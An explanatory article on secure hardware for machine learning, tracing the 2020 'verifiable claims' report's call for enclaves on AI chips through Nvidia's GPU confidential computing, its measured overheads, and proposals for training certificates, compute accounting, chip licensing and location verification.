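# Secure hardware for machine learning: the 2020 "verifiable claims" proposal and what was built on it

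## What did the 2020 report propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Secure hardware for machine learning means chips with built-in features that protect AI models and data from theft or tampering. These features also let someone elsewhere check which software a chip is running. Phones and ordinary server processors had them before AI chips did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called for adding them to AI chips. This recommendation takes up two pages of a much longer report, published in April 2020 by 59 authors from about 30 universities, companies and institutes. Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked at OpenAI at the time.

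The 2020 report is mostly about trust, and chips are a small part of it. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but such principles are not binding, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to also make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for evidence to disprove. A promise to handle customers' data under a published set of rules might qualify, given the right evidence, but a promise to act in society's interest is too vague. They compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than on an aircraft maker's publicity. They were also concerned that a developer has a reason to cut back on precautions if it cannot check whether its competitors are taking them.

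The report's ten recommendations fall into three groups. The institutional ones cover outside audits, red teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws), bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. The software ones cover audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware ones cover security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing. The project grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The choice of recommendations partly reflects who took part, because the authors concentrated on mechanisms they knew well.

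### How remote attestation works

Suppose a hospital runs a program on its patients' scans using a cloud company's computer. Ordinarily, the company's administrators could read the scans in the computer's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. It is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In the usual design, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* outlines, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only to compute. Brundage and colleagues mostly called TEEs "secure enclaves".

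The hospital cannot inspect the cloud company's computers, though, so it needs remote attestation, which provides evidence that the enclave exists and holds the right program. The steps below simplify Costan and Devadas's account of SGX, Intel's enclave technology, in *Intel SGX Explained*.

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. With the certificate it vouches that only the hardware knows the secret.
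2. The cloud company loads the agreed program into the enclave. As it loads, the processor computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone has altered the program. This hash is the measurement, $M$.
3. The hospital picks a secret random number $A$ and sends the value $g^A$, where $g$ is a publicly known number. The enclave picks its own secret $B$ and replies with $g^B$. The chip signs $g^A$, $g^B$ and $M$ together.
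4. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares $M$ with the hash of the program it agreed to. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. If both succeed, each side computes the same key, $K = g^{AB}$, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out from $g^A$ and $g^B$. The hospital encrypts the scans with $K$ and sends them.

The company remains free to load some other program. It then gets a different $M$, and no scans.

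The signature covers $g^A$, which the hospital has just generated, so the company cannot replay an honest answer it recorded last month. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this use of a fresh random value in a general framework for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The signature also covers $g^B$ so that the encrypted channel ends inside the program the chip measured, not in another program on the same machine.

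All of this depends on the key from the factory, which is the chip's root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues use that term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. The hospital therefore depends on the manufacturer being honest and on nobody having broken the chip's security. It also needs someone to have read the program, because a matching hash shows only which program is running, and a program that e-mailed the scans to a stranger would also pass attestation.

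### Why AI chips were a separate problem

Brundage and colleagues had already reviewed software-only protections. Federated learning trains a model while the raw data stay on their owners' machines. Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. Neither stops a thief from copying the model. Encrypted computation, which processes data without decrypting it, can protect the model too, but it is very slow. Hynes, Cheng and Song reported in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (2018) that a model in an enclave classified 1,111 small images a second, compared with 0.08 for Gazelle, a cryptographic system.

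So enclaves looked like the affordable option, and by 2020 they were common. The iPhone, for instance, keeps the face data for unlocking its screen in one. But they were available only on commodity processors, while the most demanding AI work was moving to accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation such as Google's TPU. The demonstrations that Brundage and colleagues cited ran on CPUs or GPUs, or passed part of the work from an enclave to a less secure chip. (They counted GPUs as commodity hardware, which reads oddly now that data-centre GPUs are the standard example of an AI chip. They did ask for more practical enclaves on GPUs, a request that Nvidia later took up with its GPU confidential computing.)

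Part of the obstacle was money, because a chipmaker has to design and test the security features again for each chip design and recover the cost from sales of that design. A hypothetical $20 million effort would add $20 to each chip in a run of a million, and $1,000 to each chip in a run of 20,000. AI accelerators in 2020 looked more like the second case. Product generations could be short and batches small, and many of the makers were far smaller than Intel or Nvidia.

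It was also unclear whether an enclave was the right design for an accelerator. Accelerators differ from CPUs in their architecture and use of chip space, and their designers might rank threats differently, for example by putting the protection of users' data first. The authors thought some layouts might need entirely new security features.

One way around the problem was to leave the accelerator unprotected and give it only work that revealed nothing about the data. Slalom, a 2018 system, did this for running trained models. An enclave on the CPU disguised the numbers, sent the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU and did the remaining steps itself. In a comparison by Hynes and colleagues, Slalom was barely faster than their own system, Myelin, which ran in a CPU enclave without a GPU. Slalom processed 35.7 images a second and Myelin processed 35.1. Slalom's method of disguising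 the numbers also did not extend easily to training.

Brundage and colleagues cited research that had broken the assumptions behind enclaves' guarantees, but argued that an attacker would still need "relatively extreme measures". Costan and Devadas had judged SGX more harshly, concluding from a detailed review of its design that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on it for remote computation.

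### The one performance figure

Brundage and colleagues gave one example, in a footnote, of how much an enclave slows training. Training ResNet-32, an image-recognition network, with Myelin in a CPU enclave took 12.9 minutes per epoch (one pass through the training data) and reached 90.8% accuracy. On an unprotected CPU, it took 12.3 minutes per epoch and reached 92.4%. Training in the enclave appears to have been about 5% slower and 1.6 percentage points less accurate.

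The accuracy loss does not come from the enclave. By default Myelin also applies differential privacy, and Hynes and colleagues published separate results without the noise:

| Training setup | ResNet-32, minutes per epoch | ResNet-32, accuracy | VGG9, minutes per epoch | VGG9, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected CPU | 12.3 | 92.4% | 6.12 | 89.5% |
| Enclave with noise | 12.9 | 90.8% | 6.68 | 84.4% |
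| Enclave without noise | 11.4 | 92.4% | 6.68 | 89.5% |

Without noise, both networks were exactly as accurate inside the enclave as outside it. ResNet-32 trained faster in the enclave than on the unprotected CPU, so something other than the enclave must have differed between those runs, and the 5% figure does not isolate the enclave's overhead. The test also used only 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels and one Intel processor, which was tiny by the standards of advanced AI even then. It is now mainly of historical use. It suggests that the enclave added little overhead on a CPU, and that the main drawback of using one in 2020 was having to work without an accelerator.

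### What the authors recommended

The report recommends that industry and academia work together to develop hardware security features for AI accelerators, "or otherwise establish best practices" for using secure hardware in machine learning. Under this wording, a good guide to using existing CPU enclaves would have satisfied the recommendation without any change to chips. The report sets no technical specification or deadline. It does welcome recent efforts to publish enclave designs openly, since outsiders can then examine the security claims.

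The 2020 report singled out one guarantee as particularly promising, namely that a model will never leave a particular chip. It did not specify a mechanism, but Birkholz and colleagues describe a typical way to protect a model on a customer's device. The owner ships the model encrypted, and a server releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. If the attested software has no function for exporting the model, even the person holding the device cannot copy it unless they break the hardware's protections.

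Brundage and colleagues saw this as a building block for more elaborate policies. Google's Project Oak, described in an appendix, illustrates the idea. In Oak, data sit in enclaves with a policy attached, and one enclave passes them to another only after checking, by attestation, that the receiver will obey the policy. The one-chip version has a weakness, because some models already had to run across several machines, according to a footnote elsewhere in the chapter. For those models, the guarantee would have to cover a whole group of chips and the links between them.

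### What the proposal left out

These two pages concern the privacy and security of models and data. Later writers have built a good deal on them, including schemes for checking how a company trains its models or where its chips are, but none of those schemes appear in the section itself. The closest material is in the chapter's introduction. According to the introduction, remote attestation can show which version of a program is running or how long a computation took, and such checks could assure a cloud customer that the provider is not secretly substituting a weaker model for the one it advertised.

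A separate proposal, on measuring computing power, involves no new chip features. Brundage and colleagues asked one or more AI labs to work out in great detail how much computing a single project used, and to report on whether others could do the same. Labs had no common standard for this, and a plain count of operations can mislead because, for example, an operation on 8-bit numbers makes different demands on hardware from one on 64-bit numbers. With better figures, an auditor might notice that a lab owns far more computing power than its audited project used, and ask what the rest was used for. The report did not go as far as calling for comprehensive reporting by everyone.

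The report's appendix on arms control comes closest to the later ideas. It describes hardware as "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second and inspectors can count and track chips as physical objects. The appendix calls this discussion exploratory and warns of major practical obstacles.

The report's conclusion is modest about the whole programme, noting that the subtitle refers to supporting verifiable claims, not ensuring them. People may not check a claim even when they can, because customers often choose convenience over the privacy they say they want. Exposing a false claim may change nothing if the people it harms have little power, so the report considers regulation necessary as well.

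The limit most relevant to secure hardware is that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, but society tends to care more about the general ones. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of safety, which is harder to verify as a whole than performance on one safety metric. Attestation is a very narrow check. It can assure the hospital that a program with a certain hash is running on a genuine chip, but testing and audits are needed to determine whether that program reads scans accurately or does equally well for all groups of patients.

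## Do AI chips now have the security features the report asked for?

Nvidia's AI chips mostly do. Since 2023, Nvidia has offered data-centre GPUs with a root of trust, an isolated area for code and data, and remote attestation. Brundage and colleagues had found these features on ordinary processors but not on accelerators. The protection can slow the chips slightly or considerably, depending on how well the software suits it. It now covers groups of eight GPUs and, in the newest generation, a rack of 72, but the largest training runs need far more chips.

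### From research designs to a product

Two designs for protected GPUs predate the 2020 report. Graviton (2018) would have changed the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the CPU, and HIX (2019) would have changed the connection between the two chips. But academics could not alter Nvidia's hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Graviton's designers could only test it by emulation, and that HIX did not protect against hardware attacks on the connection or the GPU's memory. Researchers had more freedom with other accelerators. ITX (2023), a design for the chips of the British company Graphcore, added less than 5% overhead on a development board.

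Nvidia could change its own chips, and it started with a feature for protecting films, which kept decoded video in a part of GPU memory that most of the chip could not copy from. Nvidia developed this idea into the first commercial system for GPU confidential computing in its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. It opened the system to early users in July 2023.

### How GPU confidential computing works

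The GPU cannot do this alone. It extends a confidential virtual machine, a TEE on an Intel or AMD server processor that is large enough to hold a whole operating system. If the hospital from the earlier example wants to run a large model on its scans, its program starts in that virtual machine and hands the heavy computation to the GPU. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process on an H100, largely by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. In outline:

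1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns the root of trust, a secret identity key, into the GPU and certifies it.
2. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Small security processors on the chip check the signatures in sequence.
3. A hardware firewall shuts the rest of the server out of most of the GPU's memory and nearly all of its control registers, through which an administrator could otherwise inspect and reconfigure the chip.
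4. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two sides derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on the H100.
5. The GPU signs an attestation report holding up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. If everything matches, the user can declare the GPU ready for work.
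6. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a staging area in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered or replayed them, and decrypts them into its protected memory. Results come back the same way.

The hospital needs evidence about both chips, because anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also gains control of the GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes a service that checks the two sets of measurements together.

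Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register addresses that the host can see. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what all of those 1,042 addresses do.

The GPU and driver also left the headers readable on the channel that carries the driver's commands, although they encrypted the commands themselves. Someone controlling the host could follow the activity, and might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers in those headers. Gu and colleagues reported this to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers too. They could not establish how the system protects the path that carries users' own data and models, because that software is closed source.

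### What Blackwell added

Hopper at first allowed each virtual machine only one protected GPU, too few for the largest models. Nvidia then added a mode that gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server. In this mode the GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, because encrypting the traffic would have slowed them down.

Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware on those links. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which up to eight GPUs serve one virtual machine and encrypt what they send each other. The software arrived later than the hardware. In release notes from August 2025, Nvidia (2025) still limited each virtual machine to one B200, the main Blackwell data-centre chip. In the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*,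 a customer later reported eight B200s working with a newer driver. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected group to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Nvidia's product page.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's main memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stay encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026) write in *The Serialized Bridge* that only a firewall protects the data, citing the H100 study by Gu and colleagues.

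Nvidia's documentation suggests, but does not prove, that the B200 relies on the firewall rather than encryption to protect data in its memory. In the release notes, Nvidia states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory outside the package, encrypts its memory traffic. The B200's entry contains no such statement. Asad and Grunseid also omit GPU memory from their list of the connections that the system encrypts. Speed tests don't help much, because good encryption hardware might slow the memory very little. It is safest to assume that anyone who gets past the firewall or into the package can read the data in a B200's memory.

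### What the protection costs

Protection barely slows arithmetic on the GPU. On a B300, a later Blackwell chip, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU. With protection on, the speed of copying from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second.

How much this matters depends on the work, and the published figures are far apart:

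| Source | Work | Chips | Loss from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a model, tuned software | 4 B200s | 1.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a model, tuned software | 8 B200s | About 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a model, stock software | 1 B200 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training, 16-bit dense model | 8 B200s | 13% longer per step |
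| Yin and Wang | Generating text, default settings | B300 | 13.0–27.6% of throughput |
| Nvidia | Serving a model, tuned software | B300s | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |

Asad and Grunseid ran every test twice on the same server and disks, once with protection and once without. For their main serving result, they used a model with 229 billion parameters and repeated each run five times. The 1–3% figure applies to fairly long answers. In a series of single runs on eight GPUs, the loss was 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 14.4% for answers of 256. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

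A small test program shows where much of the loss on stock software comes from. To produce each token, a CPU sends the GPU a long series of small jobs called kernels. Asad and Grunseid's program imitated a model of 36 layers, with five matrix multiplications per layer and one at the end, which makes about 181 kernel launches per step. They timed a step in four conditions:

| How the CPU submits the work | Protection off | Protection on | Ratio |
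|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| All kernels as one recorded graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in all four cases. When the CPU launches the kernels one by one, each launch crosses the encrypted command channel. Recording the whole step as a graph lets the CPU submit it all at once, which nearly eliminates the penalty.

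Asad and Grunseid turn this into a rule that estimates the added time by multiplying the number of launches by about 12 microseconds. That gives 181 × 12 ≈ 2,170 microseconds here, but the step took 3,714 microseconds longer, or about 20 per launch. They do call 12 a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch on an eight-GPU setup, so the rule is better for explaining why the step slows down than for predicting by how much.

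The 34–39% loss had a related cause. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, that copy delays the rest of the work. Moving the copy to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without confidential mode.

The slowdown in training is harder to remove with software, because it comes from the encrypted links between GPUs. With protection on, a training step for a dense model of 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, slowed by 11%. Asad and Grunseid put the slowdown at 10–13%, but their third training run, with 8-bit numbers, took 24% longer per step. That run was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so it may not represent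 well-tuned 8-bit training.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Wang mostly used vLLM, another popular serving program, with its default settings. Protection reduced text-generation throughput by 13.0–27.6%, but by only 1.1% for a service with a capped request rate. In the case they examined most closely, they traced nearly all the delay to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU. Each copy took 32 microseconds without protection and 1,389 with it.

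The quickest remedy was to switch off a vLLM feature that overlaps one step with the next. On one model, this raised throughput with protection from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. An unprotected machine with the feature on reached 4,522, so the loss fell from 21% to 9%. Yin and Wang attribute almost none of the remaining 9% to confidential computing, since an unprotected machine also slows down when the feature is off. That explanation is fair, but the customer still gets 9% less throughput than on an unprotected machine with the feature on.

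They also tried a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without protection. On these numbers, the patch closed about half of the gap and reached 92% of unprotected speed, although the abstract describes it as recovering up to 92% of the gap.

So most of the disagreement comes from differences in software. The 1–3% figure was measured on a patched program, and the 13.0–27.6% figure on one used more or less as shipped. Asad and Grunseid measured an even larger loss on stock software than Yin and Wang did. The workloads also differed, and most of the B300 results are single runs because Yin and Wang had the machine only for a limited time.

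Researchers also disagree about what causes the slowdown, which matters for deciding which part of the software to fix. Asad and Grunseid attribute vLLM's slowdown to kernel launches. Yin and Wang reject that explanation because launching kernels separately slowed their machine about equally with and without protection. Nvidia's engineers are closer to Asad and Grunseid, writing that the delay in submitting work is often the larger factor.

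All of these authors have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang for Phala, both confidential-computing companies, and Nvidia sells the chips. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own test showed an average loss of just under 4% across 14 settings. Still, all three groups found single-digit percentage losses for at least some realistic workloads, and Yin and Wang published many results that would discourage customers.

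### What is still missing

On Blackwell, the attestation evidence does not cover the whole machine. Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches connecting the GPUs, runs on the host, which the server's operator controls. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can verify the virtual machine and each GPU, but not which version of Fabric Manager ran or where the switches may send traffic. According to Nvidia, attestation does measure the switches' configuration in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. That mode gives one customer all the GPUs and switches, whereas Blackwell can divide them among several customers. Link encryption should limit what a misrouted transfer reveals, but Yin and Wang did not test this.

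Scale is a bigger problem when using these features for a frontier training run. Neither study measured training across several servers. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA, but Nvidia lists that feature as incompatible with confidential computing, so data moving between servers have to pass through both CPUs and the encrypted staging areas. Asad and Grunseid did not time that whole route, but one part of it, the encrypted link between a GPU and the CPU in its own server, carried only about 10 gigabytes a second. When they trained on eight GPUs, communication accounted for the whole performance loss. With thousands of GPUs the loss could be far above 13%, but these tests don't show how large it would be.

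A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU exchange data directly with the protected virtual machine, without the staging area. Blackwell's designers planned for it, but Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging as of driver version 590. The Linux kernel gained the first pieces of TDISP support in February 2026.

All of these measurements come from Nvidia hardware, so they do not show how Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct or Huawei's Ascend chips compare. Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs inside what the company describes as hardware-secured enclaves.

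### Who uses it

Nvidia's product page lists several users but does not give the share of their work that runs in confidential mode. Apple plans to use Nvidia GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests on servers and began on Apple's own chips. Deepgram, a voice AI company, and the security firm Fortanix use the technology to protect audio and model weights on the premises of regulated businesses. Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to let a business run SpaceXAI's proprietary models on its own site without being able to read the weights. This comes close to the guarantee that Brundage and colleagues found most promising in 2020, except that the model stays within a protected system instead of on a single chip.

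## What could such chips prove or enforce about training, use and location?

Secure AI chips could help a developer prove which program and data produced a model. They could also stop their owner from doing certain kinds of work, or help show which country they are in. So far, researchers have built prototypes that certify training, and Nvidia offers a tool that customers can use to verify where their chips are. Schemes for accounting for all of a company's computing, or for enforcing rules on it, have been designed but not built.

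The aim has also shifted since 2020. Brundage and colleagues mainly wanted to protect a company's models and data from other people, whereas most of these schemes would let an outsider check on or restrain the chip's owner.

### Proving how a model came about

A company that sells a scan-reading model to a hospital might state that it trained the model on scans from consenting patients, half of them women. The company cannot publish the scans to prove this, but it could supply a workload certificate, which is a signed record of the code, data and hardware used to produce a model.

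Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a prototype that issues such certificates from Intel's SGX enclaves. The process is roughly this:

1. The company loads a training program into the enclave, and the processor measures it.
2. The program hashes the training data $D$, the description of the network $A$ and the training settings $T$.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights, $W$.
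4. The enclave signs the hashes together, which gives a certificate of the form $\text{Sign}(h(D), h(A), h(T), h(W))$.

If training started from an existing model, the certificate should also include the hash of that model's weights. Otherwise the company could start with a model already trained on forbidden data.

The hospital checks the signature against Intel's certificates. It also needs to know from the source code that the program signs only after it has done the training. If the company later swaps one scan, $h(D)$ changes and the certificate no longer matches the data.

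The certificate alone does not show the patients' sex or whether they consented. A second measured program can count the patients by sex and sign the result next to the same $h(D)$. A chip cannot determine consent, so an outside body has to examine the records and sign a statement about $h(D)$. Duddu and colleagues therefore assume two roots of trust, the chip's manufacturer and the certifiers who vouch for facts outside the machine. All these statements contain the same hash, so the hospital can link them without seeing any scans.

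The method also works for single answers. A certificate can tie an input and an output to the hash of the model that produced the output, so a provider could not substitute a cheaper model unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues had raised this worry in 2020.

Supporters value these schemes mainly because a regulator can check a claim without receiving the model or the data. Cryptography can do the same without trusting a chipmaker, but it takes a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge proof of training, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. It took 72 seconds per pass through about 262,000 records for a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning. With an enclave, the added work is mostly hashing and signing, which they expected to be negligible if the training already runs in a TEE.

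Moving from SGX to GPUs is difficult because the GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings, not the model it is training. The certificate would have to come from software in the confidential virtual machine, which sees the code and data before they go to the GPU. A large run would also need many such machines to sign for their parts, and a way to show that the parts belong to the same run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a step of this kind among the unsolved problems: given trustworthy system software, work out what code a chip is running and where the model and data are, even if the owner has tried to disguise them.

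Testing a finished model is a smaller job. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The prototype runs a benchmark inside a TEE, so the auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

### Accounting for everything else the chips did

A developer can hold an accurate certificate for one model while training a forbidden one on other chips. To rule that out, an inspector needs an account of all the developer's computing.

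In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify how a model was trained. A chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how every snapshot was produced. The inspector would check this by re-running a short stretch of the training and comparing the result with the saved weights, since repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

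Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 5% of a company's chips hold traces of a forbidden run, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. Inspectors would need a larger sample if the share were smaller, but a large training run needs many chips or a long time, and both leave more snapshots to find.

The accounting itself is simple arithmetic. Take 1,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ FLOP (floating-point operations) per second, and assume they achieve 40% of that in practice. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

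$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The same month contains 30,000 chip-days. If the developer's certificates cover 24,000 of them, the remaining 6,000 could have supplied about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly two thirds of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The inspector now knows how large a secret project could have been, though the gap doesn't prove there was one, because chips also break down and sit idle.

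The 40% utilisation figure is the weak point in this calculation. If the certified chips actually ran at 50%, the developer could have used the extra capacity for something else. Ten percentage points over 24,000 chip-days is about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the same amount as the 6,000 missing chip-days. A certificate covering everything a chip did would reveal this, but one covering only the declared program would not. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation as an open problem, and they also discuss how to count operations that a developer performs twice.

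Certification cannot reveal chips that inspectors don't know about, because a certificate is evidence only about the chip that signed it. Shavit's plan therefore included monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody could gather a large stock of untracked chips. Baker and colleagues also separate checking the declared uses of computing from checking that there are no undeclared ones, and they rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. They limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would not be checked.

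All this goes well beyond the 2020 report's proposal that a lab measure the computing in a single project. Brundage has moved in the same direction. He co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he published with many co-authors in January 2026, includes computing hardware in what auditors would examine at its highest level of assurance.

### Rules that the hardware applies

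Snapshots and certificates let someone discover a violation afterwards. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed hardware that could also prevent one. Their design, flexHEG, puts a guarantee processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. This processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and can report on them, or block any that break a rule.

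One possible rule would cap the computing used to train any one model. The guarantee processors could keep a running total for each set of weights, sign it, and pass it along whenever the weights move to another chip. Once the total reached the cap, they would stop forwarding training work for those weights. Other rules might allow a model to run only on approved chips, or only after it had passed certain tests. The guarantee processors would need access to a lot of information to enforce these rules, including the weights, but they would only have to disclose whether the rules were followed.

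Such a processor could enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one, which could stop somebody's work without making anyone safer. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a model used fewer than some number of operations, or scored below some level on a test of dangerous abilities, doesn't establish whether the model is safe.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that suspicious parties can inspect it, and the rules to be updatable, because nobody knows which rules will be needed in five years. Updating creates the hardest political problem in the scheme, because whoever can sign an update can change what every chip will do. If that is the manufacturer or its government, foreign buyers have good reason to refuse the chips. If many parties must sign, no single party can abuse the power, but any of them may be able to delay an urgent change. Baker and colleagues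 favour requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and warn that verification without such restraints could concentrate information and power.

### Licences, limits and off-switches

Two proposals from January 2024 involve less flexible hardware. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that a chip might need an operating licence that expires. A regulator could decline to renew the licence if someone had smuggled the chip or used it in breach of the terms of sale.

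Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND developed two mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. With offline licensing, the owner installs a signed licence for a limited amount of use and has to obtain another when it runs out. The chip does not need an internet connection. The second mechanism, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. A buyer could run ordinary jobs on a small cluster but could not combine many small purchases into one machine for training a frontier model.

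Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China and other countries, which also blocks many harmless uses. Chips that cannot join a giant cluster were meant to let some exports go ahead, because they might be safe enough to sell. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that verifying how buyers use exported chips could bring American companies more revenue than banning sales to whole countries.

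Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through a chip, each of which checks for a valid licence and can disable the part of the chip around it. An owner trying to escape the licence would gain almost nothing by defeating a single block. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. With 10,000 blocks of under 40,000 transistors each, the design would add at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

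Nvidia's public objection is mostly about who should hold the off-switch, which redundancy does not settle. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that built-in controls of this kind would help hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the US government designed with a backdoor for itself. Researchers found flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's location finder.

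If chips need a licence that expires, a thief who stole the key used to sign licences could keep chips running that should have stopped. An attacker who shut down the licensing office for long enough could stop everyone's chips. Longer licences reduce the risk from an outage, but they also give a smuggler more time with a working chip. I don't see how designers could avoid this trade-off.

### Location and the Chip Security Act

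Verifying where chips are is the use closest to becoming law, because smuggling is already a problem. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That was enough for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

A chip can give evidence of its position without a satellite receiver. Brass and Aarne describe the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after $t$ seconds puts the chip within a distance

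$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

of the server, where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Singapore, and a server there receives the reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 km away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network delays an honest chip too. The method also assumes that the signing key is still inside the chip.

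A company could comply with the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, without adding any new feature to its chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, one that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. The definition includes physical measures, such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Commerce would choose which mechanism to require, and would have to require only one.

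Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text doesn't require periodic inspections to be unannounced, so a smuggler could move or borrow chips before the inspectors arrive. That reading seems right, although the quoted passage doesn't stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

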